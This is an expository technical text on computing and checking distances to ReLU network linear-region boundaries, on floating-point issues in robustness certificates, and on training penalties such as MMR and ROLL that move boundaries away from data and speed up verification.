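The same reasoning applies to the choice of the next token. Ma and Wolfinger show that the final linear layer divides its input space into one convex polyhedron per vocabulary token. The inequalities that define each polyhedron are those of a max-pooling unit whose inputs are the token scores. If a bias-free RMSNorm comes just before this layer, the distance from r to the boundary where token s ties with the top-scoring token c is (w_c − w_s)·r / ‖w_c − w_s‖_q, with the gains again folded into the weights.

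### A bias turns the boundary into a cone

With a bias b, the neuron switches where w·r = −bρ(r). Dividing both sides by ‖w‖_2 ‖r‖_2 gives

cos θ = −b / (√d ‖w‖_2),

where θ is the angle between r and w. The boundary thus consists of all vectors at one fixed angle θ_0 to w, which is a cone around the line through w. If |b| is larger than √d ‖w‖_2, no such angle exists and the neuron never switches.

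The l_2 distance still has a closed form. The nearest point of the cone lies in the plane through r and w, so the distance is

‖r‖_2 sin|θ − θ_0|

when the two angles differ by less than 90 degrees, and ‖r‖_2 otherwise. With b = 0.5 in the example, θ is 79.7 degrees and θ_0 is 108.4 degrees. The distance is 2.40, and the nearest point is (0.62, 4.34). The gradient ratio gives 2.52. For w = (−1, 0.5) and b = 1, the ratio is 2.31 and the true distance is 2.42, so with a bias the ratio can also be too small. The smallest of the cone distances over all neurons is still the distance to the first switch, even though the region is no longer a polyhedron.

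LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the mean of r's coordinates. Subtracting the mean of w's entries from w has the same effect, and the RMSNorm formulas then apply to the centred vector. LayerNorm usually has its own learned shift, which acts as a bias, so its boundaries are usually curved.

### Measurements in large models

Balestriero and colleagues computed MLP-level distances in Llama 2 and Mistral. For each token and layer, they divided each unit's absolute pre-activation by its weight norm and kept the smallest result. The minimum, mean and standard deviation of these distances over the tokens are three of the seven features they extracted per layer. Computing all the features for a prompt took about 0.06 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.22 seconds with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

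A linear classifier using these features separated toxic from non-toxic text with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 (1 is perfect). The distances evidently carry information about the text, but they aren't distances to region boundaries, because the neurons use SiLU, which has no breakpoint at zero. Llama's MLP also multiplies each gate's output by another linear function of the same input, so even with ReLU gates, its output within a region would be quadratic instead of affine.

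*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* examines why a few coordinates of the hidden vectors in many models grow thousands of times larger than the rest. It proves that a large enough coordinate pushes the vector away from every hyperplane of a layer if each neuron gives that coordinate enough weight. A second theorem extends this to a ball around the input of a residual ReLU network, but it allows the ball to grow by a factor of 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest operator norm of the weight matrices. With α = 1, certifying a radius r would require the twelfth layer's hyperplanes to be more than 2,048r away.

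The theorems do not cover attention or normalisation. The RMSNorm derivation partly fills this gap, because the single-layer result applies directly to r when there is no bias. For w = (1, −0.5, 0.1), raising the third coordinate of r = (3, 4, 0) to 100 increases the distance to the boundary from 0.89 to 9.80 when measured in r, but reduces it from 0.31 to 0.17 when measured in the normalised vector. A larger change in r is then needed to reach the boundary, mainly because the normalisation shrinks changes in r more when the coordinate is large.

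The paper's experiments count boundary crossings instead of measuring distances. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) introduced this count in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* and called it local complexity, a name Patel and Montúfar also use for their density. The program takes a small step forwards and backwards from the input along 12 perpendicular directions, runs the network on these 24 points, and counts the neurons whose pre-activations don't all have the same sign. The steps had length 0.005 for the transformers below.

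| Model | Crossings, unchanged model | Largest activations set to zero | Random activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M (general text) | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

Removing the four to six largest activations brought many more boundaries close to the input, while removing random ones made almost no difference. Removing the largest activations also damaged the models: the small GPT's accuracy fell from 63% to 26%. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect on the boundaries. In Pythia 1.4B, the number of crossings fell during pretraining as the large activations grew.

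In a ReLU network, one crossing proves that a boundary lies within 0.005 of the input, but a count of zero doesn't rule one out, because 24 points can miss a nearby boundary, as random rays can. Pythia's neurons use GELU, so its crossings are sign changes rather than gating changes.

The exact MLP formula applies to the model in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a two-layer transformer whose ReLU MLPs each have 256 neurons and no biases. Across 220,738 samples, the first MLP had 67,313 different gating patterns and the second had 145,834, an average of about 1.5 samples per pattern in the second. These counts measure how finely the regions divide the data, but not how close a typical vector is to a boundary.

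## Checking a computed distance

Most mistakes in a program that computes the boundary distance still produce a small, plausible positive number. The tests below catch the common mistakes. Each test needs only a few forward passes, and they are best run in order, in 64-bit floating point.

### Crossing the predicted boundary

The program predicts that neuron k switches first, at a distance r from the input x. To test this, we run the network normally at two points along the direction of the shortest path from x to neuron k's hyperplane, one at distance 0.99r from x and one at 1.01r. The gating pattern at the first point should be the same as at x. At the second point, only neuron k should have changed state.

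In the example network, neuron 4 is predicted to switch at (0.94, 0.48), a distance of 0.0632 from the input (1, 0.5). At the two test points, (0.9406, 0.4802) and (0.9394, 0.4798), z4 is 0.002 and −0.002 respectively, and no other neuron changes state.

The way the test fails usually shows what is wrong:

- **Another neuron switches before 0.99r.** The reported distance is too large, because the program left that neuron out or overestimated its ratio. For example, a program that uses only the first layer predicts that neuron 1 switches at 0.354, but neuron 4 turns off after 0.071 on the same path.
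- **Neuron k switches too early or too late.** Its gradient, the norm or the units are wrong.
- **Several neurons switch together.** This is usually harmless. They may share a hyperplane. Also, a neuron with no constant has a pre-activation of exactly zero when everything that feeds it is off, so it can switch on together with the neuron before it.

Passing the test proves that a boundary lies within 1.01r, but a nearer boundary could lie in a different direction. For instance, a program that left out neuron 5 would pass at (1.35, 0.3), even though neuron 5's hyperplane is the nearest one there.

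Two further checks deal with this. The number of ratios must equal the number of ReLUs, and a step δ inside the region must change neuron j's pre-activation by g_j·δ, apart from rounding. To test the second condition, one can take a random step of length r/2, run the network once and compare the predicted and actual changes for all neurons. A wrong gradient goes unnoticed only if the step is exactly perpendicular to the gradient's error, which has probability zero for a random direction. For example, the step (0.01, 0.03) from (1, 0.5) changes the five pre-activations by 0.04, −0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.006, as the gradients predict.

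### Rescaling the neurons

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, must not change the boundary distance, as in the earlier example with neuron 5. Lee and colleagues use this rescaling in a proof to make every pre-activation on the training data at least 1 in absolute value.

A power of two is a convenient choice for c, because multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two causes no rounding unless the result overflows or underflows. The distances before and after scaling should then agree to the last bit if the program adds the terms in the same order. In a convolution, c applies to a whole filter. With batch normalisation, c multiplies γ and β instead of the incoming weights.

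This test detects a tiny constant added to the denominators. With 10^−6 added, the distance at (1, 0.5) is still 0.0632. Rescaling neuron 4 by c = 2^−20 shrinks its gradient to about three times the added constant, and the reported distance falls to 0.0475.

The check should rescale neurons in every layer. Suppose a program mistakenly divides by the norm of a neuron's own weights instead of the norm of its input gradient. Rescaling neuron 4 leaves its wrong ratio at 0.082, because the numerator and denominator grow together. Rescaling neuron 1 by 2 reveals the error, because it changes neuron 4's incoming weights from (2, 1, −1) to (1, 1, −1) and raises the wrong ratio to 0.115.

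The table shows which tests catch six mistakes at (1, 0.5). The correct distance is 0.0632 in l_2 and 0.05 in l_∞.

| Mistake | Reported distance | Contact point | Random step | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the second layer | 0.354 | fails | passes | passes |
| Uses each neuron's own weights as its gradient | 0.082 | fails | fails | fails |
| Picks the neuron with the smallest pre-activation | 0.5 | fails | passes | fails |
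| Differentiates activations, not pre-activations | 0.0632 | passes | fails | passes |
| Adds 10^−6 to each denominator | 0.0632 | passes | passes | fails |
| Uses the largest gradient entry for l_∞ | 0.0667 | fails | passes | passes |

Two of these programs compute the right distance for this example but would be wrong on others, so a correct answer on one known example is weak evidence that the code is right.

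### Rays and random points

The distance at which any ray from x leaves the region is an upper bound on the boundary distance, so one ray that leaves before the reported distance proves that the reported distance is too large. The most useful rays point at the hyperplanes with the next smallest ratios. Bisection is the best way to follow the rays, because errors in the gradients can't affect it. Lee and colleagues return the lower end of the final interval, which can be up to 10^−7 below the true exit distance, so a comparison should allow for that gap.

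In high dimensions, sampling random points in the ball and checking that they all have the same gating pattern as x is an unreliable test, because it almost always passes even when the radius is far too large.

To see why, suppose the nearest hyperplane is at distance r and a random step has typical length 2r. With d inputs, one can draw each coordinate of the step from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2r/√d. The component of the step towards the hyperplane has the same distribution, whatever the hyperplane's orientation. The step crosses the hyperplane only if this component exceeds r, which is

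r / (2r/√d) = √d/2

standard deviations. For 784 inputs, this is 14 standard deviations. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t is about e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)) for large t. At t = 14 this is 8 × 10^−45, or about 10^−44. If the point lies exactly 2r away in a uniformly random direction, the probability is even smaller, about 3 × 10^−51.

Having many hyperplanes nearby doesn't help random sampling much. Even if 3,072 of them were equally near, the probability that a random point crosses any of them would be at most about 2 × 10^−41. With one nearby hyperplane, a radius seven times too large would pass a check of 10,000 random points about 73% of the time.

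The sampling test works much better in two dimensions, where one third of the points at twice the boundary distance from (1, 0.5) lie beyond neuron 4's hyperplane. A test that works on a small plotted example can therefore be useless on images.

### Units and the 8-bit pixel step

Networks usually receive normalised inputs, which changes the unit of distance. Lee and colleagues subtract 0.1307 from every MNIST pixel, which leaves distances unchanged, and then divide by the standard deviation, 0.3081. They compute the distance in these normalised inputs and multiply it by 0.3081 to get the distance for pixels between 0 and 1. Skipping this multiplication would make every distance 3.25 times too large.

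If the coordinates have different standard deviations, a single factor doesn't work, and one has to divide each gradient entry by its coordinate's standard deviation before taking the norm. Suppose the example network's x1 is a raw measurement divided by 0.5 and x2 is unscaled. Neuron 4's gradient with respect to the raw inputs is then (6, 1), and the l_2 distance is 0.2/√37, or 0.0329. Multiplying the old distance by 0.5 would incorrectly give 0.0316.

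The safest solution is to make the normalisation the network's first layer and compute everything from raw inputs. The contact-point test then also checks the units. If the test starts from normalised inputs, it passes even when the final conversion to raw units is wrong.

Another useful check for images is to compare the distance with the smallest change that an image file can store. An 8-bit pixel takes the values k/255, where k is a whole number from 0 to 255. Two different images therefore differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.0039, in some pixel, and their distance in any l_p norm is at least that large. If x is a stored image and the radius is below 1/255, the ball around x contains no other storable image.

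The ordinary MNIST network that Lee and colleagues trained had a median l_2 distance of 0.0006, less than a sixth of a pixel step. The guarantee of a constant gradient within that distance is correct, but it covers no other image that could be saved in the same format. It can still matter for inputs that don't lie on a grid, such as physical measurements.

The number of images in a ball also depends on the norm. An l_2 ball of radius √m/255 is just large enough for m pixels to change by one level each. An l_∞ ball of radius 1/255 lets every pixel change by one level, so it contains up to 3^784 images.

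### Comparing the average with the number of neurons

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a rough guide to how large the distance should be. They prove that for a randomly initialised ReLU network with N neurons and a uniformly random input from a bounded set, the mean l_2 distance to the nearest boundary is at least

c / (C_bias · C_grad · N).

Here c is a positive constant, C_bias is the highest value of any bias's probability density, and C_grad bounds the average size of the neurons' gradients.

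The theorem requires the weights and biases to be independent and to have probability densities, so it doesn't apply to a network that starts with all biases at zero. With the usual scaling of the initial weights, C_grad remains moderate unless the network has many narrow layers.

The proof bounds the mean distance using A, the boundary area per unit of volume. Points within ε of a boundary fill at most about a fraction 2εA of the volume, ignoring the places where boundaries meet. All other points are at least ε from a boundary, so the mean distance is at least ε(1 − 2εA). Choosing ε = 1/(4A) gives a lower bound of 1/(8A), and the expected value of A is at most proportional to C_bias · C_grad · N.

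Hanin and Rolnick's measurements are more useful as a check than their theorem. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST to between 95% and 98% accuracy and computed the distance at 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as the training images. The average distance rose quickly early in training and then fell more slowly, staying between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout. Training and test images gave similar results.

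The theorem doesn't predict these constants. The initial biases had a standard deviation of 0.001, so their density peaked at about 400, and the guaranteed minimum was far below the measured averages.

For a network with 1,200 neurons, the measured range is 0.0003 to 0.00125. Lee and colleagues used a network of that size, and their median of 0.0006 falls within this range. An average ten times higher suggests that the computation omits layers or uses the wrong units, unless the training method was designed to move boundaries away from the data. A very low average may mean that many inputs lie exactly on boundaries, as all-black images do when the first layer has no biases.

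This check needs an average over many inputs. In one network that Hanin and Rolnick examined, distances for individual points varied over many orders of magnitude, so a single distance far outside the range is not evidence of an error. It is unclear whether the same constants hold for convolutional networks.

### Rounding errors

Floating-point rounding matters most for neurons close to switching, which determine the boundary distance. A pre-activation near zero is often a sum of large terms that nearly cancel, but the rounding errors in those terms don't cancel.

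A common worst-case estimate for the error in a sum of n products is n × u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. For 32-bit numbers, u is 6 × 10^−8. If a neuron has 300 inputs and the absolute values of its products add up to 10, the error could reach 0.00018. Typical errors are much smaller, but a computed pre-activation of 0.0001 doesn't strictly prove that the neuron is on. With 64-bit numbers, the worst-case error is about 3 × 10^−13.

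The contact-point test also needs 64-bit numbers. For a distance of 0.0006 spread evenly over 784 pixels, the extra 1% moves each pixel by 2 × 10^−7, only three or four times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1.

If a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, the distance is zero too, unless the neuron's gradient is also zero. A zero pre-activation also means that more than one gating pattern fits the input. Hinz and van de Geer prove that all of these patterns give the same pre-activations at x, although the gradients of later neurons can differ. If two hyperplanes are tied for nearest, rounding may change which neuron the program reports, but it barely affects the distance.

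A rigorous certificate has to account for every rounding error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes one way to do this, interval arithmetic with directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The certified ratio is then the smallest possible |z_j| divided by the largest possible gradient norm. For example, if the computed bounds place z4 between 0.199 and 0.201 and its gradient norm at no more than 3.163, the certified ratio for neuron 4 is 0.0629.

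If the interval for a neuron's pre-activation contains zero, the neuron could be active or inactive. All later gradients could then belong to the neighbouring region, so the program should either report a distance of zero or repeat the calculation with higher precision.

Exact arithmetic avoids this problem. Floating-point weights are fractions, and a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares them, so every pre-activation and gradient is also a fraction. Even checking an l_2 distance needs no square root, because one can test z_j² ≥ r²‖g_j‖_2² instead. In the example, the exact squared distance is 0.04/10 = 1/250.

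Checking with exact fractions is slow. Murray (2026) found them far too slow for large networks in a related calculation, bounding the operator norms of weight matrices (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*). Using 64-bit numbers and tracking their rounding errors was orders of magnitude faster and still gave guaranteed upper bounds on the norms.

Even an exact certificate describes the network as a mathematical function, but the program that runs the network may behave slightly differently. Szász and colleagues point out that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and that the order of additions can change a result. Two graphics processors, or two runs on the same one, could therefore compute different states for a neuron whose pre-activation is very close to zero.

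Murray looked for cases in which this invalidates a robustness certificate. In each case, a certifier using exact arithmetic certified that the class could not change within a given radius, but the network, running in floating point, gave a different class within that radius. The table shows the approximate radii for the cases found.

| Number format | Relative error u | Radii of false certificates |
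|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 × 10^−4 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10^−8 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| 64-bit | 1 × 10^−16 | 1 × 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

The inputs were points that the search had moved very close to a decision boundary. On ordinary test images, at the usual much larger radii, it found no false certificates for normally trained networks. But even ordinary images tend to lie very close to gating boundaries, at a median distance of 0.0006. This distance falls inside the 16-bit range, so 16-bit arithmetic is probably too coarse for computing such distances. If the measured 1/N scaling also held for the residual network with 1.44 million neurons in its first layer, its average distance would be about 10^−6 or less, where even 32-bit arithmetic becomes doubtful.

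The rounding error depends on the network's parameters as well as the number format. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the rounding errors in the output grew by about six orders of magnitude. At a radius of 0.3, the search then refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for test images.

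Jia and Rinard (2020) show in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can systematically exploit floating-point rounding errors, and conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively. A simple precaution is to compute all pre-activations in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If the two results for a neuron differ by about the magnitude of its pre-activation, the 32-bit distance is unreliable.

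### When the position and the stored pattern disagree

Programs that move from region to region often store the current position and gating pattern separately, and rounding can leave the position slightly outside the region that the pattern describes. Hinz and van de Geer encountered this mismatch when designing their method for minimising ReLU networks.

Suppose a program moves from (1, 0.5) to the boundary at (0.94, 0.48), records neuron 4 as off and continues in the same direction. Because of rounding, z4 may still be 10^−17 at the stored position. The formula for the next switch then gives neuron 4 again, a tiny distance ahead, and the program wrongly turns it back on.

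Hinz and van de Geer prevent this by using the stored states to decide which neurons can switch. An "on" neuron can switch only if its pre-activation is falling along the ray, and an "off" neuron only if its pre-activation is rising. In the example, neuron 4 is off and its pre-activation is falling, so the program ignores it. If the position is slightly outside the region and the ray points further away, the rule allows a small negative step back to the boundary.

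When the program moves along a boundary, rounding may tilt its direction slightly away from parallel. The program therefore keeps a list of the neurons whose hyperplanes it is following and ignores any switching on or off by those neurons. Hinz and van de Geer also suggest occasionally correcting the position by solving the linear equations that set these neurons' pre-activations to zero.

Computing the pattern and the pre-activations in the same forward pass is enough for a single boundary distance. If a program takes the pattern from a 32-bit run and the pre-activations from a 64-bit run, some pre-activations may have signs that don't match the pattern, so the program should check every sign before it computes any ratios.

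## Training networks to have more distant boundaries

With ordinary training, the nearest boundary is often closer than one 8-bit pixel step, but training can also move it farther away. While the gates stay fixed, every pre-activation z_j and gradient g_j is a polynomial in the weights and constants. The ratio |z_j| / ‖g_j‖_q is therefore differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can be used to increase it.

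The obvious penalty subtracts the boundary distance from the usual loss L. For each training example (x, y), the network minimises

L(x, y) − λ · min over j of |z_j| / ‖g_j‖_2,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2019 on a toy problem with two inputs, and it did enlarge the regions around the training points. They nevertheless call the objective rigid and expect it to hinder optimisation.

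One reason is that the minimum distance depends on a single neuron per input. In a network with 1,200 neurons, each image provides a training signal for only the nearest hyperplane, not for the many others slightly farther away.

Dividing by the gradient norm also makes the training signal erratic. The derivative of the ratio |z_j| / ‖g_j‖_2 with respect to that norm is −|z_j| / ‖g_j‖_2². At (1, 0.5) in the example network, this derivative is −0.02 for neuron 4 and −2.5 for neuron 5, so similar neurons can produce updates of very different sizes.

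The reward also has no upper limit. Training can keep increasing the distance by raising the biases, but once every neuron is on for all the training data, the network is only a linear classifier.

### The maximum margin regulariser

Croce and colleagues (2019) use hinge terms, which fall to zero once a hyperplane is far enough away. Let d_i be the distance from x to the i-th nearest neuron hyperplane, and m_i the signed distance to the i-th nearest decision hyperplane. Their maximum margin regulariser (MMR) is

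(1/k_B) Σ max(0, 1 − d_i/γ_B) + (1/k_D) Σ max(0, 1 − m_i/γ_D),

where the sums run over the k_B nearest neuron hyperplanes and the k_D nearest decision hyperplanes. The total loss is the usual cross-entropy plus λ times this penalty. The targets γ_B and γ_D worked best when they were equal and 1.5 to 2 times the radius to be certified. The distance m_i is negative if the network prefers the wrong class, so the penalty never rewards moving a misclassified image deeper into that class.

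With γ_B = γ_D = 0.5, k_B = 2 and l_2 distances, neurons 4 and 1 contribute 0.874 and 0.293 at (1, 0.5), which average to 0.583. The decision term is 0.845 because the local decision hyperplane is 0.077 away. The term uses this distance in place of the distance to the real decision boundary, which is 0.25.

Moving several hyperplanes at once speeds up training. Croce and colleagues start with the nearest 10% of neurons and reduce this share to 2% by the end. Ranking the neurons by distance requires the gradient norm of each one, so this penalty can't use the faster method of estimating the average norm from a few input axes.

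The next table shows how often the one-region test gave the exact distance to a class change in l_2, with and without the penalty.

| Images | Hidden layers | Exact, ordinary | Exact, MMR | Test error, ordinary | Test error, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1 | 1.12% | 99.97% | 12.27% | 11.15% |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.14% | 94.86% | 11.28% | 12.82% |
| Clothing | 1 | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
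| MNIST digits | 1 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |

(For the first network, the paper also gives a count of 12,596 out of 12,630 images, which is 99.73%.)

The one-region test succeeds more easily when the decision boundary is close. In the one-layer networks, the smallest class-changing perturbations found averaged 0.69 for signs and 1.69 for digits, while a convex relaxation certified a mean radius of 0.69 for both. The contrast between signs and digits therefore doesn't mean that the penalty made the sign classifier more robust.

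Penalising only the distance to the decision boundary is not enough. For the ten-layer traffic-sign network, it reduced the mean certified radius from 0.64 to 0.12, with a similar test error. For the one-layer digit network, it reduced the certified radius from 0.69 to 0.35, although attacks needed equally large perturbations in both cases, and that network's test error fell from 1.51% to 0.93%.

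Results were weaker for convolutional networks. The one-region test gave an exact answer for 0.09% of clothing images and for none of the digits or signs. On traffic signs, the mean certified radius rose only from 0.06 to 0.09. Weight sharing is a likely reason. Each first-layer filter on MNIST defines 196 hyperplanes with only 16 weights and a bias, so training can't move the hyperplanes independently.

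The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the data. The table gives results for convolutional networks in l_∞, where Croce and colleagues combined MMR with adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within the radius. The table lists the upper bounds on robust error that verifiers could prove.

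| Images | Radius | Test error, ordinary | Test error, combined | Robust error limit, ordinary | Robust error limit, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.19% | 100% | 3.6% |
| Clothing | 0.1 | 9.50% | 14.50% | 100% | 30.7% |
| Traffic signs | 4/255 | 7.11% | 14.88% | 99.5% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 24.63% | 35.38% | 100% | 54.2% |

The digit network loses little accuracy, but the traffic-sign network makes twice as many errors on unmodified images.

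### The ROLL loss

Lee and colleagues remove the division instead. Rescaling a neuron doesn't move its hyperplane, so one can require |z_j| ≥ 1 for every neuron and training input without changing any distance, provided no pre-activation is exactly zero. Each ratio is then at least 1/‖g_j‖_2, and shrinking the gradients guarantees a larger distance. Turning the requirement into a hinge term gives the ROLL loss, short for "robust local linearity":

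L(x, y) + (λ/N) Σ [‖g_j‖_2² + C · max(0, 1 − |z_j|)],

where the sum runs over all N neurons and C sets the weight of the hinge term. Each neuron's term resembles the objective of a support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, but it needs no labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried using only the neurons with the largest terms. Averaging over all neurons made the results less sensitive to the other settings, and it allows the fast estimate from a few input axes. Deep neurons share the weights of earlier layers, so their gradient norms are strongly correlated, and reducing one tends to reduce others.

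At (1, 0.5) in the example network with C = 1, the five terms are 2.5, 2, 5, 10.8 and 0.94. Neuron 4, whose hyperplane is nearest, contributes about half of the total. Neuron 3 contributes the second most, even though its hyperplane is the farthest. Unlike the distances, the terms also depend on the scale of a neuron's incoming weights and constant. Multiplying neuron 5's by 10 raises its term from 0.94 to 4 without moving its hyperplane. The ROLL loss can therefore fall without the boundaries moving, so one should measure the distances after training.

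For an MNIST network with four layers of 300 neurons, they moved a lot.

| Training | Accuracy | Median l_2 distance | Median l_1 distance | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

The median l_2 distance grew about 15-fold at equal accuracy and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. Within a radius of 0.0092, up to five pixels can change by one 8-bit level each. Within a radius of 0.0297, up to 57 can.

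The larger regions may explain part of the lost accuracy. In the 97% network, some regions contain visually similar digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7, and the network has to separate them with a single affine function.

The gains were smaller for the recurrent network that identifies speakers. Its median l_2 distance rose from 0.000061 to 0.000207 at equal accuracy, and to 0.00125 with a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy. Lee and colleagues chose these settings using the test data, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

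For the 18-layer residual network on 299 × 299 colour images, the comparison uses the largest gradient change that a search found around each image, not exact distances. ROLL reduced the median of this change by only 6% and the largest value by 29%, while accuracy stayed about the same (80.8% against 80.7%). This is weak evidence that the method enlarges regions at that scale, because a gradient can change less even if the nearest boundary hasn't moved.

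### Why verifiers run faster

If the boundary distance is at least ε, every neuron is stable on the ball of radius ε and a verifier has no cases to split. The worst-case number of cases doubles with each unstable neuron, so making ten more neurons stable divides that number by about 1,000. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives this scaling for verifiers based on branch and bound.

Croce and colleagues measured the effect with a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images, using an l_∞ radius of 0.1 and a limit of 120 seconds per image. The solver took almost 2,000 minutes on the ordinary convolutional network. The limit allows at most 2,000 minutes for 1,000 images, so the solver must have timed out on nearly all of them. On networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images. A stronger penalty helped up to a point, but at λ = 3 the classifier became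 less robust and the running time rose again.

One can also train for stability directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, compute a lower bound l_j and an upper bound u_j for each pre-activation on the ball, and add the penalty

−tanh(1 + u_j l_j)

for each neuron. The product u_j l_j is positive if both bounds have the same sign, which means that the neuron is stable. The penalty is steepest at u_j l_j = −1 and flattens on both sides, so training concentrates on moderately unstable neurons and hardly moves very unstable ones.

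The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which can make a stable neuron look unstable but not the reverse. In the example network, neuron 4 is stable but looks unstable at an l_∞ radius of 0.04.

On MNIST, a strong version of the penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times as fast, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker versions lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times as fast.

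These speed-ups add to the larger gains from making the weights sparser. With adversarial training alone, the verifier averaged 2,970 seconds per image and proved 19% of the images robust. Even before any stability penalty was added, penalising the sum of absolute weights and removing tiny weights cut the average to 12 seconds and raised the proven share to 89%.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the stability penalty made the network easier to verify but not more robust. The share of images proved robust rose from 7.1% to 20.3%, but accuracy under attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%.

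Fromherz and colleagues' projection method took a median of 0.058 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network trained for stability, while the mixed-integer solver timed out on all 100 test images. The projection method proved 86 images robust, but the network classified only 27 of those correctly.

Croce and colleagues compared the two penalties on the same convolutional architecture. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MMR with adversarial training gave a robust error of 3.6%, while stability training gave 4.9% to 5.7%. On CIFAR-10 the proven limits were almost equal, but MMR had a lower test error. Small differences mean little because the MMR figures cover only the first 1,000 test images, while the others cover the full test sets.

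The 2018 and 2019 speed-ups don't apply directly to current tools. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that leading verifiers no longer rely solely on mixed-integer formulations.

### Work since 2024

Recent work mostly aims to reduce the number of unstable neurons. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this without computing bounds. During training, its method searches the ball for a perturbed input whose pre-activations differ as much as possible from the original's, then penalises the difference in each layer. It measures the difference by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two pre-activation vectors.

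The table compares their method with the stability penalty on an MNIST convolutional network with 1.9 million parameters, trained for an l_∞ radius of 0.3. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Test radius | Stable neurons, stability penalty | Stable neurons, consistency | Images verified, stability penalty | Images verified, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% | 96.6% |
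| 0.2 | 4.3% | 68.7% | 1.5% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Combining the two raised the verified share at radius 0.2 to 88.5% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. At radius 0.3, the consistency method alone kept half of the neurons stable, but this still left too many cases for the verifier to finish any proof.

A high share of stable neurons doesn't imply a large boundary distance, because a single unstable neuron puts a boundary inside the ball. The neurons closest to switching also have little effect on cosine similarity. The pre-activation vectors (0.01, 1, −2) and (−0.01, 1, −2) have a cosine similarity of 0.99996, even though one neuron has changed state.

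Another approach, linearity grafting, replaces selected ReLUs with learned linear functions. These have no switching point, so the grafted neurons are no longer included in the minimum that gives the boundary distance. Replacing neuron 4's ReLU with the identity in the example network would raise the boundary distance at (1, 0.5) from 0.063 to 0.354, but it would also change the network's output wherever neuron 4 is off. In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) graft the unstable neurons that most loosen the bounds on the next layer, in networks of up to 17 million parameters.

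They also add a loss meant to push each remaining unstable neuron towards fully on or fully off. The loss is 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), where s = u/(u − l). As printed, this formula is smallest at s = 0 and largest at s = 1, so minimizing it only pushes neurons off, which doesn't match the stated aim. Anyone implementing the loss may want to check the formula first.

Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trains networks that stand in for a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem. Penalties added during training reduce the width of the interval bounds, the number of unstable neurons and the looseness of the solver's linear relaxation. These penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude while keeping accuracy competitive. A stable neuron is one that stays active or stays inactive over the whole input box, so each stable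 neuron means one fewer hyperplane in that box. The networks predict a single number, so these results may not transfer to image classifiers.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) found that ordinary regularisation also made such problems faster to solve, while dropout made them slower.

A network needs boundaries near the data to fit a complicated function, so distant boundaries are not always desirable. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) therefore penalises large pre-activations early in training, which draws hyperplanes towards the data, and then gradually weakens the penalty. ROLL's hinge term does the opposite, penalising pre-activations that are too small.
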